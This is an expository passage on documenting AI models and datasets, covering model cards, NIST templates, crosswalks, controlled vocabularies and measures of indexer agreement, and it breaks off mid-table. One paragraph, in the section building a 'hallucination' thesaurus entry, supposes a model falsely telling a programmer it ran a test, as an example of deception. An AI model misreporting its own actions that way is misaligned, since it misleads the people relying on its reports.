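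Their comparison of platforms also shows how records can look more consistent than they are. The five platforms that described Llama identically used different fields for different models, so they shared a description of Llama but had not agreed on how to describe models. Only Kaggle put all three model families into its own template. A shared description of Llama is convenient for readers, but doesn't help them compare it with Vicuna. Even Vicuna's own cards label the field for its makers differently. It is "Developed by" on ModelScope and GitHub, and "Organizations developing the model" on OpenI and Hugging Face.

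Each team responds by proposing another set of fields. Qin and Jiang propose seven main classes and 22 subclasses. Mamirov and colleagues propose eight sections, with 23 subsections according to their text but 36 according to their table.

Making fields compulsory does not guarantee a useful record either. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested a stricter kind of record, the AI bill of materials, which lists a model's components, licence and origins in machine-readable form. They used a free program to generate a record from the repository of each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. Every record had all four compulsory fields, but those fields hold the name and version of the format and the serial number and version of the record, so the program can fill them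 in without any information about the model.

Fields with information from the model card were only 19.5% complete on average. Just 39% of the records named a dataset, and 17% had an entry for technical limitations. The description field had an entry in 99.99% of records, but only 211 of those entries were more than placeholder text. A compulsory field will probably be filled in, but the usefulness of its entries should be checked separately.

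### The NIST templates

NIST's draft guidance, by Amironesei and Dunietz, combines the two designs. It has one template for datasets and one for models, which share six main fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights and restrictions, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. The dataset template adds one more, composition and provenance, and the model template adds two, design and training. Only identifying descriptors is compulsory. Governance is recommended in both templates, composition and provenance is recommended for datasets, and the rest are optional. Developers can fill any field with free text, structured values, links or smaller fields of their own, and can add more main fields.

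Because so few fields are compulsory, two conforming records may have almost nothing in common. One developer might publish a model's name and test results, while another publishes a name and a licence. Both have followed the template, but a reader can't compare the two models' test results or licences. Even the identifying fields may not match, because one developer could identify its model by version number and the other by file hash.

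The draft contains a partial answer to this objection. If any information in a record fits a field's description, the developer must put it, or a reference to it, in that field. Developers must also keep irrelevant material out. A developer who publishes test results can't put them only under "Highlights", and a program looking for them needs to check one field instead of the 52 headings that Mamirov and colleagues found. A blank is also easier to interpret, because a record that follows the rules and has no evaluation field contains no test results.

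The rule makes information easy to find, but comparing it is still difficult. When the evaluation field is missing, readers can't tell whether the developer ran no tests or kept the results private. Even when two developers both fill it in, one may provide a table and the other a vague paragraph. People can also disagree about which field a piece of information belongs in. A weakness a developer finds in testing could reasonably go under either intended use or evaluation, since the draft's more detailed version has places for limitations in both.

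That version is what NIST calls a profile and librarians call an application profile. It adapts a general element set to one use by specifying which fields are required and what may go in them. Anyone can write a profile; a group of hospitals, for example, could write one that requires test results for each age group. Profiles may add fields and make optional ones compulsory, but they may not relax or contradict the basic template, so records written under different profiles still have the same main fields available. A developer who claims that a record conforms has to state whether it follows the basic template or a particular profile.

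An annex to the draft provides a default profile for each template. The profiles divide the main fields into dozens of smaller ones, and the rule about putting information in its proper field applies to those too. Few of the fields are compulsory. For models, the main requirement beyond the identifying details is the licence, which a developer must give when releasing a model under one. Training data and evaluation results are only recommended, and a developer can omit every recommended field and still claim to conform.

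The default profile for datasets is stricter. If outsiders can use a dataset, its developer must give its version and release date, which are only recommended for models. The developer must also give some information about what the dataset contains and how they built it, disclose any personal information they know it includes, and describe how they checked it if they intend it for a particular task. The version seems to matter at least as much for models, since developers often replace weights without changing the name.

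A few of the smaller fields also let a developer record that there is nothing to report. A developer whose dataset has no added labels can say so in the annotation field, and can enter "unknown" for the period the dataset describes. This takes a few seconds and avoids an ambiguous blank. NIST could usefully offer the same option for every recommended field.

Amironesei and Dunietz based the default profiles on what stakeholders told NIST they commonly needed. Bajcsy and Keyrouz propose also comparing the NIST templates regularly with the cards on Hugging Face and updating the templates to match common practice. Their test of whether a card follows the September 2025 version of the template is lenient. A card passes if one of its headings matches one in the template, and in one version of the test, matching a quarter of the heading's length is enough.

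Common practice helps in choosing what to call things, but it is a poor guide to what developers should disclose. Mamirov and colleagues found that more than 90% of their 100 cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model gives its answers. A template based on frequency would leave out subjects that developers avoid, such as interpretability.

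### Moving a card from one set of fields to another

To combine records that have different fields, people use a crosswalk, a table that maps the fields of one element set onto those of another. Library crosswalks have often gone wrong. Jackson and colleagues examined about 900 harvested records by hand and found many mistakes in the conversion from MARC to Dublin Core. MARC has one field for publication details, with separate parts for place, publisher and date. Some institutions had copied the whole field into Dublin Core's publisher element, so one record gives the publisher as "New York : Aldon Music, Inc., 1951". A search by date would miss this record. In another record, the title element also names the song's composer, Neil Sedaka, and its lyricist. The people who set up these conversions had matched fields by their general meaning without checking what each part contained.

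A crosswalk for a model card involves similar choices. The left column below lists the headings of the Vicuna card on ModelScope and GitHub, as Qin and Jiang reproduce them. The next two columns list the closest matches in basic Dublin Core and in NIST's default profile.

| Heading on the card | Dublin Core | NIST default profile | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed by | Creator | Developer | Nothing |
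| Model type | Description | Algorithm and architecture | Dublin Core: a separate place for the architecture |
| License | Rights | License | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned from model | Source or relation | Lineage | Dublin Core: the fact that the connection is fine-tuning |
| Model sources (repository, blog, paper, demo) | Relation, used four times | Source URL and citation; no obvious place for the blog or demo | Dublin Core: which link is which. NIST: a standard place for two of the links |
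| Uses | Description | Intended use | Dublin Core: a separate place for uses |
| How to get started with the model | Description | No obvious place; the developer can add a field | Both: a standard place for instructions |
| Training details | Description | Training protocol and training dataset reference | Dublin Core: a separate place for training |
| Evaluation | Description | Evaluation | Dublin Core: a separate place for results |
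| Difference between different versions of Vicuna | Description | Version information or change log | Dublin Core: a separate place for versions. NIST: the side-by-side comparison, if each version has its own record |

Six of the ten headings end up in Dublin Core's description element. A person can still read all the text, but a program can no longer separate the test results from the instructions or turn the Dublin Core record back into the original card.

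On a model card, "model type" usually refers to the design of the network. Dublin Core's type element is for the broad kind of thing being described, which for Vicuna would be software, so the similar names are misleading in the way Jackson and colleagues describe. The parent model is harder to place. Dublin Core defines a source as something from which the item derives, which fits the parent of a fine-tuned model well, but Jackson and colleagues would reserve the element for the original of a digital reproduction. Whichever element a converter chooses, they should use it every time.

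Converting to the NIST template loses much less information, because its designers had models in mind. The converted Vicuna card would meet the basic template as long as it identified the exact version of the model. It would not meet the default profile, because none of the card's headings provides a version number for the card itself. This is easy to fix on GitHub, which gives every revision of a file its own identifier. The governance field is harder to fill, because the card has no section on governance and a crosswalk can only move existing information.

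Losses are harder to notice when software converts thousands of cards at once. The fields for intended use and evaluation metrics were empty in all 97,940 records that Erfan and colleagues generated, yet Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of the cards they read. The two samples differ, but not by enough to explain this gap. The program most likely failed to transfer the information from the cards. Someone who saw only the converted records might conclude that none of the cards had evaluation metrics.

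Jackson and colleagues recommend that institutions sharing their records publish the crosswalk they used and offer the original records alongside the converted ones, so that others can correct mistakes or make a better conversion. For model cards, offering the originals could be as simple as linking each converted record to the exact revision of the card it came from.

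## Choosing the terms allowed in each field

A good crosswalk can put "Convolutional Neural Net" and "Convolutional Neural Network" in the same field, but a program searching that field will still treat them as two kinds of model. People filling in shared fields can choose their own words, and their choices differ more than most designers expect.

Psychologists at Bell Laboratories began measuring the problem in the early 1980s. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five settings. In every setting, two people had less than a 20% chance of favouring the same word.

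In one experiment, 48 secretarial and high-school students looked at text that an author had marked for correction and wrote instructions for another typist. The researchers kept only the main verb of each instruction. Two people used the same verb for the same correction about 8% of the time. Each kind of correction appeared twice, and a single person used the same verb both times in only 34% of cases.

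In another experiment, the researchers gave 24 cooks 188 recipes for main courses and told them that their job was like that of a librarian making a card catalogue. Pairs of cooks chose the same first keyword for a recipe 18% of the time. The eight cooks who taught cookery classes agreed with one another no more often than the novices did. Expertise in machine learning may not help developers agree on words either.

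Arithmetic shows why finding a better word is not enough. Suppose a share *p*₁ of people choose the first word for a recipe, *p*₂ the second, and so on. The chance that two people choose the same word is *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …. The square of the most popular word's share is one term in this sum, so it can't be larger than the total. If the total is 0.18, the most popular word's share is at most the square root of 0.18, or about 42%, so more than half the people looking for the recipe would try another word first.

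Giving an item several keywords works much better than giving it one. The researchers estimated that the three most popular keywords for a recipe would include a cook's first choice about 60% of the time. In their simulations, long lists of alternative words improved success three- to fivefold. The synonyms in a controlled vocabulary help in the same way if they include the words readers are likely to try.

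Wording can vary even within one company's document. Some developers release a model with a system card, a longer kind of model card with detailed test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Two days later the company issued corrections, including changes from "behaviour" and similar spellings to the American forms, and from "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Nobody can make such corrections by hand across the more than a million cards that unconnected authors have put on Hugging Face.

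### Building an entry for "hallucination"

To librarians, a thesaurus is a controlled vocabulary with links between its terms. The usual procedure for building one can be tried on "hallucination", a common but contested word for false statements that a language model presents as fact.

The first step is to collect terms people already use. In 1911 the British librarian E. Wyndham Hulme named this principle literary warrant. A heading belongs in the vocabulary because there are documents on its subject, whether or not it fits anyone's scheme of knowledge. Later compilers added user warrant, which draws on the words people type when searching.

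System cards provide plenty of warrant for the term "hallucination", though developers divide the subject differently. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 has one section on hallucinations and another on deception. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions hallucinations among the general limitations of such models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the card has separate tests for "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations". The same part of the card covers honesty, including truthfulness, avoiding deception and expressing the right amount of uncertainty. NIST's 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI uses "confabulation" instead.

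The second step is to choose the preferred term. "Hallucination" is more widely used, but it suggests that a model perceives things, and NIST recorded the complaint that such words make software sound human. "Confabulation" avoids that suggestion of perception, but it is also a psychiatric term, and fewer people would search for it. A compiler who follows warrant will choose "hallucination".

Next, the compiler points synonyms to the preferred term. A good test is whether someone searching for one word would want everything filed under the other. "Confabulation" passes as a synonym for "hallucination", but "factual error" does not, because a model may accurately repeat a mistake from a document the user supplied, and many people wouldn't call that a hallucination. "Fabrication" is borderline, since it can also mean deliberate invention.

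The fourth step is to add broader, narrower and related terms. Compilers check that everything the narrower term covers also falls under the broader term, but not the reverse. All hallucinations are output errors, but only some output errors are hallucinations, so "output error" can be the broader term. "Factual hallucination" and "input hallucination" can be narrower terms. If only one developer uses them, there is little warrant for them, and a cautious compiler might wait before adding them. "Deception" is a related term because it is a separate concept that someone reading about hallucinations may also want to look up.

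People do not naturally agree on these hierarchies. The Bell Laboratories team gave 30 New Jersey homemakers items from a swap-and-sale noticeboard and asked them to complete sentences of the form "All ___ are ___", moving from particular apples to apples, then fruit, then food. Two people gave the same first category for an item about 14% of the time. A compiler therefore has to choose a hierarchy and publish it.

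Finally, the compiler writes a scope note. The hardest boundary here is with deception. Suppose a model tells a programmer that it ran a test when it did not. One developer could count this as a hallucination, because the statement is false. OpenAI's GPT-5 card treats misreporting of the model's own actions as deception. Either choice is defensible, but a thesaurus needs one of them. The finished entry might look like this:

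| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Preferred term | Hallucination |
| Synonyms that point to it | Confabulation; AI hallucination |
| Broader term | Output error |
| Narrower terms | Factual hallucination; input hallucination |
| Related terms | Deception; honesty; calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
| Scope note | Use for a statement that a model presents as true and that is false or has no support in the material it was asked to use. For a false report of the model's own actions, use "Deception". Do not use for an answer that the model marks as a guess. |

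Someone will object to almost every line of the entry. Under this scope note, for example, a summary contains a hallucination if it adds a true fact that is missing from the original article. But a developer who disagrees can see the rule and say where their own card departs from it. Without the entry, a reader may not notice that two developers mean different things by the same word. The entry doesn't make their hallucination rates comparable, because the developers may still have used different tests.

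### Which fields suit a closed list

Building such an entry for every word in a model card would waste effort. Only some fields suit a closed list, meaning one from which the writer must choose.

*Ontology is Overrated* (Shirky, 2005) argues that libraries' methods are a poor fit for the web, but its list of conditions under which classification works is a useful guide to choosing terms. The things to classify should be few and stable, with formal categories and clear edges. It also helps to have expert cataloguers, users who know the system, and an authority whose judgement they accept. Shirky's example is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which has expert users and a body that decides which sets of symptoms count as which diagnosis.

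Shirky's conditions for a closed list can be applied to each field separately. Hugging Face as a whole seems to be the kind of place where he would expect a closed list to fail, because it has over two million models and no authority over how people describe them. But a closed list could work for the licence field, because most of the models use one of a few dozen licences, and each licence has a fixed text.

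| Field | Available list | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | SPDX identifiers, such as "Apache-2.0" | Good for standard licences, poor for those a developer wrote for one model |
| Language | ISO 639 codes, such as "en" or "eng" | Good for human languages; no codes for programming languages |
| File format | Internet media types, such as "text/csv" | Good, apart from new or unusual formats |
| Permitted uses of data | Data Use Ontology | Good in health research, less tested elsewhere |
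| Task | Lists on each platform, such as Hugging Face's "text-generation" | Fair; general-purpose models do many tasks |
| Intended use | None in common use | Poor; needs prose |
| Limitations and harms | Several competing lists of risks | Poor; needs prose, perhaps with tags |

SPDX is a Linux Foundation project that gives each of several hundred licences a short identifier. Developers who might have written "Apache 2", "Apache License v2" or "ASL 2.0" can all use "Apache-2.0", so a program can group their models. The identifiers standardise only the wording, and a developer can still pick the wrong licence. Some AI companies write their own licences. Hugging Face has added several of these to its list of permitted values and provides "other" for the rest, so models marked "other" can have very different conditions.

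Even a well-established code list needs instructions for its use. ISO 639 has a two-letter code for French, "fr", and two three-letter codes, "fre" and "fra", because librarians already used "fre" when the standard adopted "fra". A profile that requires only "ISO 639" therefore permits all three. It should specify one part of the standard and what to enter for a collection of computer code, since ISO 639 does not cover programming languages.

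A fixed list of tasks can put models with very different uses under the same tag. A model that answers medical questions and one that writes detective stories may both have the tag "text-generation". The tag correctly describes the form of their output and helps someone who wants to exclude image generators, but it doesn't help much with deciding what either model is good for.

Intended use is harder to describe with a fixed set of terms because the conditions matter. A developer might intend a model to sort English-language radiology reports by urgency in hospitals where a radiologist reads every report the same day. The tag "healthcare" would help people find the model but omit the language, the deadline and the radiologist's review. A hospital that relied on the tag alone could use the model in a way the developer had never considered. A sensible record would pair a broad tag for searching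 with a prose statement that people have to read before using the model.

### Linking to an outside vocabulary

No single organisation could maintain good lists of terms for every subject that datasets cover. Version 1.1 of Croissant, which MLCommons released in January 2026, lets people describing a dataset use terms that others already maintain.

The describer declares a short prefix for the outside vocabulary, such as "wd" for Wikidata, and can then refer to its entries by prefix and number. MLCommons describes links at three levels. A whole dataset can link to the identifier of a disease or event, so that people can find datasets on that subject across several platforms. A column in a table can link to a term that explains what the column measures. The values in a column can also be given a type. In one example, a column of web addresses links to Q515, Wikidata's number for the concept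 of a city, so software can expect values such as Q90, the number for Paris.

Links make differently named columns comparable. One sample file has a column called "population" and links it to Wikidata's property for population. If another dataset has a column called "inhabitants" with the same link, a program can match the two by the link alone.

The describer still has to choose the vocabulary, find the right entry and copy its number correctly. One person might link a dataset about Alzheimer's disease to Wikidata while another links a similar dataset to MONDO, a specialised vocabulary of diseases. Both links would be correct, but a program would need a crosswalk between the two vocabularies to match the two links. A research community could avoid this by agreeing on one vocabulary in its application profile.

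Mistakes in links are also harder for people to see than mistakes in words. MLCommons' specification describes one sample file as allowing "General Research Use" for non-commercial purposes, but the file links to a narrower code, for health, medical or biomedical use. A person who reads the description would think that a linguist could use the data, while a program that follows the link would deny the linguist access. If this mistake can appear in the specification itself, dataset creators will make it too. MLCommons wants software agents to check automatically whether a proposed use is permitted, so a wrong link could lead to wrong decisions before anyone notices it. Software for writing Croissant files should therefore look up each code and display its official name.

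### The argument over closed lists

Gebru and colleagues' reason for preferring open questions applies most strongly to the fields where mistakes do the most harm. Their datasheet includes questions about whether the people in a dataset consented to its collection and use and, if so, how the creators requested consent and whether people can later revoke it. A creator could choose "yes", "no" or "not applicable" from a menu in a second, but to answer in prose they have to remember what happened, and may realise that nobody planned for people revoking their consent.

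This is a good argument for keeping the question open-ended, but it doesn't rule out adding a controlled term. A creator can write the explanation first and then choose the term that best summarises it. Readers would then be able to search by the term and consider the explanation. Answering both parts takes extra work, which matters because many developers write no card at all, and an open-ended question doesn't prompt reflection if they leave it blank.

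Shirky objects that anyone who fixes categories in advance has to read minds and predict the future. In his view, people who write "movies", "film" and "cinema" often mean different things, and cataloguers who treat the words as equivalent destroy information about who is speaking. His sharper example is "queer politics" and "the homosexual agenda", phrases from opposite sides of an argument. As for predicting the future, a cataloguer who filed a book on Dresden under East Germany was using a category that disappeared in 1990.

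His alternative is tagging, in which everyone labels web pages with whatever words they like. He had evidence that users could reach a rough consensus. On the bookmarking site del.icio.us, 140 people had tagged one page "software", and the next most common tag, "Windows", had only 20 uses. Tags for another page were spread much more evenly, which he took as a sign that the page belonged in more contexts. Rare tags did little harm, because other users could ignore them.

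Librarians and information architects soon replied to Shirky. Peter Merholz objected to how Shirky categorized classification systems, according to *clay shirky is overrated* (2008), a post on a librarian's blog. Many of Shirky's examples are shelving schemes, which give each book only one place. Subject headings do not have this limit, so a cataloguer can give a book on Balkan art one heading for the region and another for the art.

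Differences in wording can also be meaningless. In the mailing-list message *Re: Blasphemy: Ontology is Overrated?* (Morville, 2005), the information architect Peter Morville pointed out that 554 web pages spelled Shirky's name "Shirkey". He joked that their authors must have something in common beyond their use of language. The difference between "Net" and "Network" on the two sample model cards is also meaningless, so merging the terms loses no information.

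Tagging is a poor fit for model cards. It worked on del.icio.us because many people labelled the same page, so common tags outnumbered unusual ones. A model card usually has one author or one team, so there are no other people's tags to offset an unusual choice. Shirky also argues that you will find something as long as one other person tags it as you would. That is enough for someone who wants a suitable model, but someone who needs every model trained on a faulty dataset must also find the ones whose authors used different words.

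Shirky's own plan relies on part of the library system. He observes that the Library of Congress could take in his books without adopting his categories, because every book has an ISBN, a standard identifying number. Similarly, web addresses let del.icio.us combine everyone's tags for a page. His argument against imposed subject terms does not apply to shared identifiers. People could combine free tags for AI models much more safely if each model had one reliable identifier.

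Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology writer, made a more political objection in *Metacrap* (2001). He imagines washing-machine manufacturers trying to agree on how to describe their products. A company that makes small, efficient machines wants energy consumption listed first, while one that makes flashy machines wants colour. Whatever they agree on will favour the products that score well on it. He thinks the best outcome is "a detente in which everyone is equally miserable". AI developers have similar interests. A company with small models would gain from a prominent field for energy use, and one with enormous models would probably want test scores first.

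Library schemes have the same problem even without a commercial motive. Shirky points to the religion class in the Dewey Decimal system, which gives seven of its nine divisions to the Bible and Christianity and puts other religions together in the last. On a smaller scale, the Croissant specification's record for a dataset of *Titanic* passengers uses a closed list of two genders, male and female. That list may match the historical data, but it would be a bad choice for describing the people who label images today, because some of them would have no accurate option. In a separate example about image labellers, the specification uses free text for gender.

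So the charge of bias is correct, and no choice of terms will be neutral. Free text isn't neutral either, because each developer describes its product however suits the company. A public vocabulary at least puts the disputed choice in one place, where outsiders can see it and ask for a change, though this helps only if its maintainers listen to them. Doctorow himself does not want to abandon descriptive data, which he considers useful for rough assumptions. One of his examples even supports using menus. A search of eBay for "plam" found nine misspelled listings for Palm Pilots, a pocket computer, although the sellers had every reason to spell the name correctly.

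Better search software has weakened one part of the case for controlled vocabularies. In the blog post *Are You Designing a 10% Solution?* (Durusau, 2010), Patrick Durusau used the Bell Laboratories figures to warn website owners that ordinary keyword search would miss most of their readers. Robert Barta replied in the comments that machine learning could already match words with similar meanings, and Durusau asked who decides what counts as similar. Today's language models are far better at matching such words and can easily connect "confabulation" with "hallucination", so someone looking for a single suitable model may not need a controlled vocabulary.

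Durusau's question still matters when a list has to be complete. A language model that searches ten thousand cards for every report of hallucination has to either include or exclude false claims about running a test. Without a written scope note, its choice may change from one day to the next and may differ from another model's. The software could do much of the tedious work of assigning terms if it had a scope note to follow. It should store each term beside the developer's own words, so that readers who care about the difference can still see whether the developer wrote "film" or "cinema".

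## Filling in the record and measuring how far people agree

Two people can use the same vocabulary, follow the same scope notes and still describe a model differently. Both might tag a speech-recognition model with "speech recognition", "English" and "audio", but the first might add "transcription" and "call centres" while the second adds "healthcare". Someone searching for healthcare models will then find this one only if the second person wrote the record.

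Librarians have measured this kind of disagreement since the 1960s, usually with one of two formulas. In both, *a* and *b* are the numbers of terms the two people chose, and *c* is the number both chose.

- Hooper's measure (1965): *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)
- Rolling's measure (1981): 2*c* / (*a* + *b*)

Hooper's measure divides the number of shared terms by the number of distinct terms either person used. The two taggers used six distinct tags and shared three, so they score 3/6, or 50%. Rolling's measure divides twice the number of shared terms by the combined length of the two lists, which gives 6/9, or 67%. Rolling's figure is higher unless the lists are identical or share no terms, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

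Both formulas penalise differences in the number of tags. If one person gives four tags and another gives the same four plus four more, Hooper's measure is 50%. Both formulas also count all tags equally. Leaving out "speech recognition" lowers the score by the same amount as leaving out "audio", though it would do far more harm to a search.

### What happened when two libraries indexed the same articles

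The US National Library of Medicine indexes medical articles for its database MEDLINE with terms from a controlled vocabulary, which had 27,455 headings by 2015. In 1983, Funk and Reid found 760 articles that the library had indexed twice. The duplicates were already in the database, so the indexers could not have known that anyone would compare their work.

*12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) reports agreement by Hooper's measure. It was 74.7% for check tags, a short list of routine terms, such as those for species, sex and age group, that indexers must consider for every article. It was 56.6% for places and 48.2% for the main headings, which state what the article is about. Agreement across all terms was 55.4%, higher than the 46% and 48% that two smaller studies found in 1968 and 1975.

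These were professional indexers working for one institution with one set of rules. Agreement between institutions can be much lower. Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing Consistency*, compared the US National Agricultural Library with Britain's Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux (CAB). The American library had adopted CAB's thesaurus in 1985, with some extra terms, and both organisations indexed many of the same journals. For 236 articles from 1986, they corrected spelling mistakes, changed British spellings to American ones and removed place names, which only CAB put in the field being compared. Even then, agreement was 24% for articles from an agronomy journal and 45% for those from a journal of animal nutrition.

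They used Rolling's formula, so comparing these figures with MEDLINE's makes the two organisations look too consistent. Hooper's measure would give about 13% and 29%. The gap between the journals is also partly due to the number of terms assigned. The organisations shared an average of 2.2 terms for an agronomy article and 2.6 for a nutrition article, but each assigned about nine terms to an agronomy article and fewer than six to a nutrition article.

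Reich and Biever traced the disagreement to several causes, and a better thesaurus would have removed only some of it. Indexers worked at different levels of detail. For one article, CAB used the single term "rumen gases" while the American library named three gases separately. House policy also caused disagreement, because the American library required a crop's scientific name before harvest and its common name afterwards. This policy contradicted the thesaurus, and most searchers had no way of knowing about it.

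The thesaurus was also at fault, because its 48,000 terms included many near-equivalents. One organisation wrote "planting date" where the other wrote "sowing date". The American library used "winter hardiness" where CAB used "cold resistance", but CAB used "winter hardiness" where the American library used "cold stress". A searcher who wanted everything on plants in cold weather had to try all three terms. A vocabulary for model cards that listed "robustness", "reliability" and "stability" as separate terms would probably have the same problem.

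The difference between check tags and main headings is the most useful of these results for AI documentation. A model's licence and language are like check tags because everyone has to consider them and there are few plausible answers. Its limitations are more like the subject of an article. Developers who agree closely on licence and language may still disagree on limitations.

### The trouble with "publisher"

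People also have to agree on what a field is for before they can fill it in the same way. Park and Childress (2009), in *Dublin Core metadata semantics*, surveyed library professionals, 141 of whom worked with Dublin Core, about seven elements that earlier research had identified as troublesome. Just over half of those who answered found the relation element somewhat or very difficult, and 42% said the same of source, followed by contributor (30%), publisher (26%), type (25%), format (23%) and creator (21%).

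Only 72 people explained what made the elements difficult. Of these explanations, 45% concerned overlap between elements and 41% vague definitions. One person wrote of the elements, "The issue seems to be that everyone uses them differently." Another had needed to write "extensive documentation" to separate type from format. A third, who worked in a special collection, had nowhere to put the former owners of letters, who were neither creators nor contributors.

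A survey like this shows which fields people find hard, but people can also disagree about a field they find easy. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had little difficulty with the publisher field, yet it had the lowest agreement of any field in both main studies of Croissant.

In the first of these studies, in 2024, Akhtar and colleagues recruited nine volunteers from the group developing Croissant, and three of them described each of ten popular datasets. Most of the answers were in free text, so the researchers compared them with BLEU, a machine-translation score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. The average score was 0.74 for the licence, 0.63 for the creator and 0.26 for the publisher, although the volunteers knew the format better than most dataset creators would.

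BLEU is a crude way to measure agreement, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. It compares wording, so "Google" and "Google LLC" don't fully match, though anyone would take them as the same answer. The average for publication date was only 0.31, perhaps partly because people can write the same date in many ways. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For six of the ten datasets, all three volunteers gave the licence in identical words. For MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures, one volunteer pasted in the text of the licence instead of its name, which lowered the score to 0.34. For MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, the licence score was zero.

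The second and much larger study, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill in 30 Croissant fields for each of 102 papers about datasets. Twenty-two volunteers then compared the entries with the papers and marked each entry correct, partially correct or not correct. At least three people checked each of the 3,060 entries, for a total of 9,595 ratings.

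The team measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It was 0.96 for whether a dataset is still receiving updates. It was around 0.45 for two fields that need more interpretation, how the creators cleaned the data and how they analysed the quality of its labels. It was −0.09 for publisher.

Arda and colleagues blame the definition of "publisher" for the last result. Some raters thought it meant the site that hosts the dataset, others the conference or journal where the paper appeared, and others the institution where the authors work. All three readings are reasonable, but they would give three different answers for a university's dataset that is hosted on Hugging Face and described in conference proceedings.

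High agreement can be misleading too. Agreement was 0.93 on the field for how creators filled gaps in their data, but only 4% of the papers contained anything on the subject. The raters mostly agreed that there was nothing to record, so the score is poor evidence that they would agree on how to describe a method when a paper has one. Reports of agreement should give separate figures for entries with and without content.

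### Allowing for luck

Raters who aren't paying attention can agree surprisingly often. In the CroissantMiner study, 83.4% of all ratings were "correct". If two people handed out that rating at random at the same rate, and every other rating counted as a rejection, they would still match about 72% of the time. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement that luck would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

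The hard part is estimating chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a common choice, in effect squares each rating's share of the total and adds the squares. AC1 multiplies each rating's share by the combined share of the other ratings, adds the products, and divides by the number of possible ratings minus one.

In one example, two raters check 100 entries and mark each one "correct" or "not correct". Both pass the same 90. Of the remaining ten, each rater rejects five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the entries, and 95% of all their ratings are "correct".

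- For alpha, chance agreement is about 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the score is about −0.05.
- For AC1, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the score is about 0.89.

The same ratings score very low on alpha and very high on AC1. Arda and colleagues report both because alpha can be very low when nearly all ratings are the same, even if raters rarely differ. That is a fair reason, but AC1 can be high even when raters never agree on a single error, as in the example. AC1 is a reasonable guide to whether most entries are acceptable, but alpha matters more if the raters are meant to catch mistakes.

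Either score is negative when people agree less often than the formula expects from chance. If the raters had used all three ratings equally often for publisher, AC1's chance agreement would be one third, and a score of −0.09 would mean that two raters gave the same rating only about 27% of the time. People who guess usually agree more often than that. Raters who consistently apply different definitions can agree less often, because the same entry can be right under one definition and wrong under another.

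### Checking a draft is different from filling in a blank

The MEDLINE indexers each chose terms for an article from scratch, while the volunteers in the CroissantMiner study all judged whether the same answer was acceptable. Three people who would have described how a dataset was cleaned in different ways may all accept a model's description. Their agreement shows that they found the draft acceptable, but not what they would have written themselves.

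Arda and colleagues tested how much the draft mattered by repeating the whole procedure on ten of the papers with drafts from a different model, GPT-5.4. They then scored both models against each set of approved answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the answers that began as Claude Sonnet 4.5's drafts, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.824 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.673. Against the answers that began as GPT-5.4's drafts, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.634 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.930.

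Part of this swing may be harmless, since a long answer can have more than one good version and raters may properly accept whichever they see. The volunteers also checked the drafts to some extent, supplying a correction in about 12% of their ratings. The ranking of the other models hardly changed between the two sets, so the benchmark still works for comparing them. But the starting draft clearly had a large influence on the final record. If a platform offers every developer a draft from the same model, its records will probably resemble what that model tends to write, even if a person approves each one.

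So the numbers from these studies do not belong on one scale:

| What the researchers compared | Measure | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms that two MEDLINE indexers chose for the same article | Hooper | 48% (main headings) | 75% (check tags) |
| Terms that two agricultural organisations chose for the same article | Rolling | 24% (agronomy) | 45% (animal nutrition) |
| Answers that three people wrote about the same dataset | BLEU | 0.26 (publisher) | 0.74 (licence) |
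| Verdicts that three or more people gave on the same draft entry | Gwet's AC1 | −0.09 (publisher) | 0.96 (whether updates continue) |

The 75% for check tags measures shared terms, while the 0.74 for licences measures shared sequences of words, so the similar figures don't show that people agree on licences about as well as indexers agree on check tags. Comparisons within a row are much safer. Publisher came last in both Croissant studies, even though they used different people, tasks and formulas, and this is better evidence that the field is badly defined than either score alone.

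Even library studies that use the same formula can be hard to compare. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, report agreement between indexers of roughly 10% to 60% in studies since the 1960s, and list differences between the studies that prevent pooling. Some tested students and others professionals, on anything from three summaries to thousands of books. Researchers also count matches differently. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva give half a point for related terms, such as "biomedical journals" and "scientific journals". In their worked example, one person chooses three terms and another chooses four, with one exact match and one half match. Hooper's measure gives 27% with the half point and 17% without it.

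### Scope notes, training and review

If people disagree because a term is unclear, explaining the term should help. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva tested this with 54 students and nine professional indexers, who indexed three short article summaries. Each participant used one of three versions of the same vocabulary. The first was a plain list of terms with synonyms, the second added broader and narrower terms, and the third also gave every term a scope note.

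| Participants | Plain list | Standard thesaurus | Thesaurus with scope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Professionals | 55.7% | 31.3% | 23.7% |

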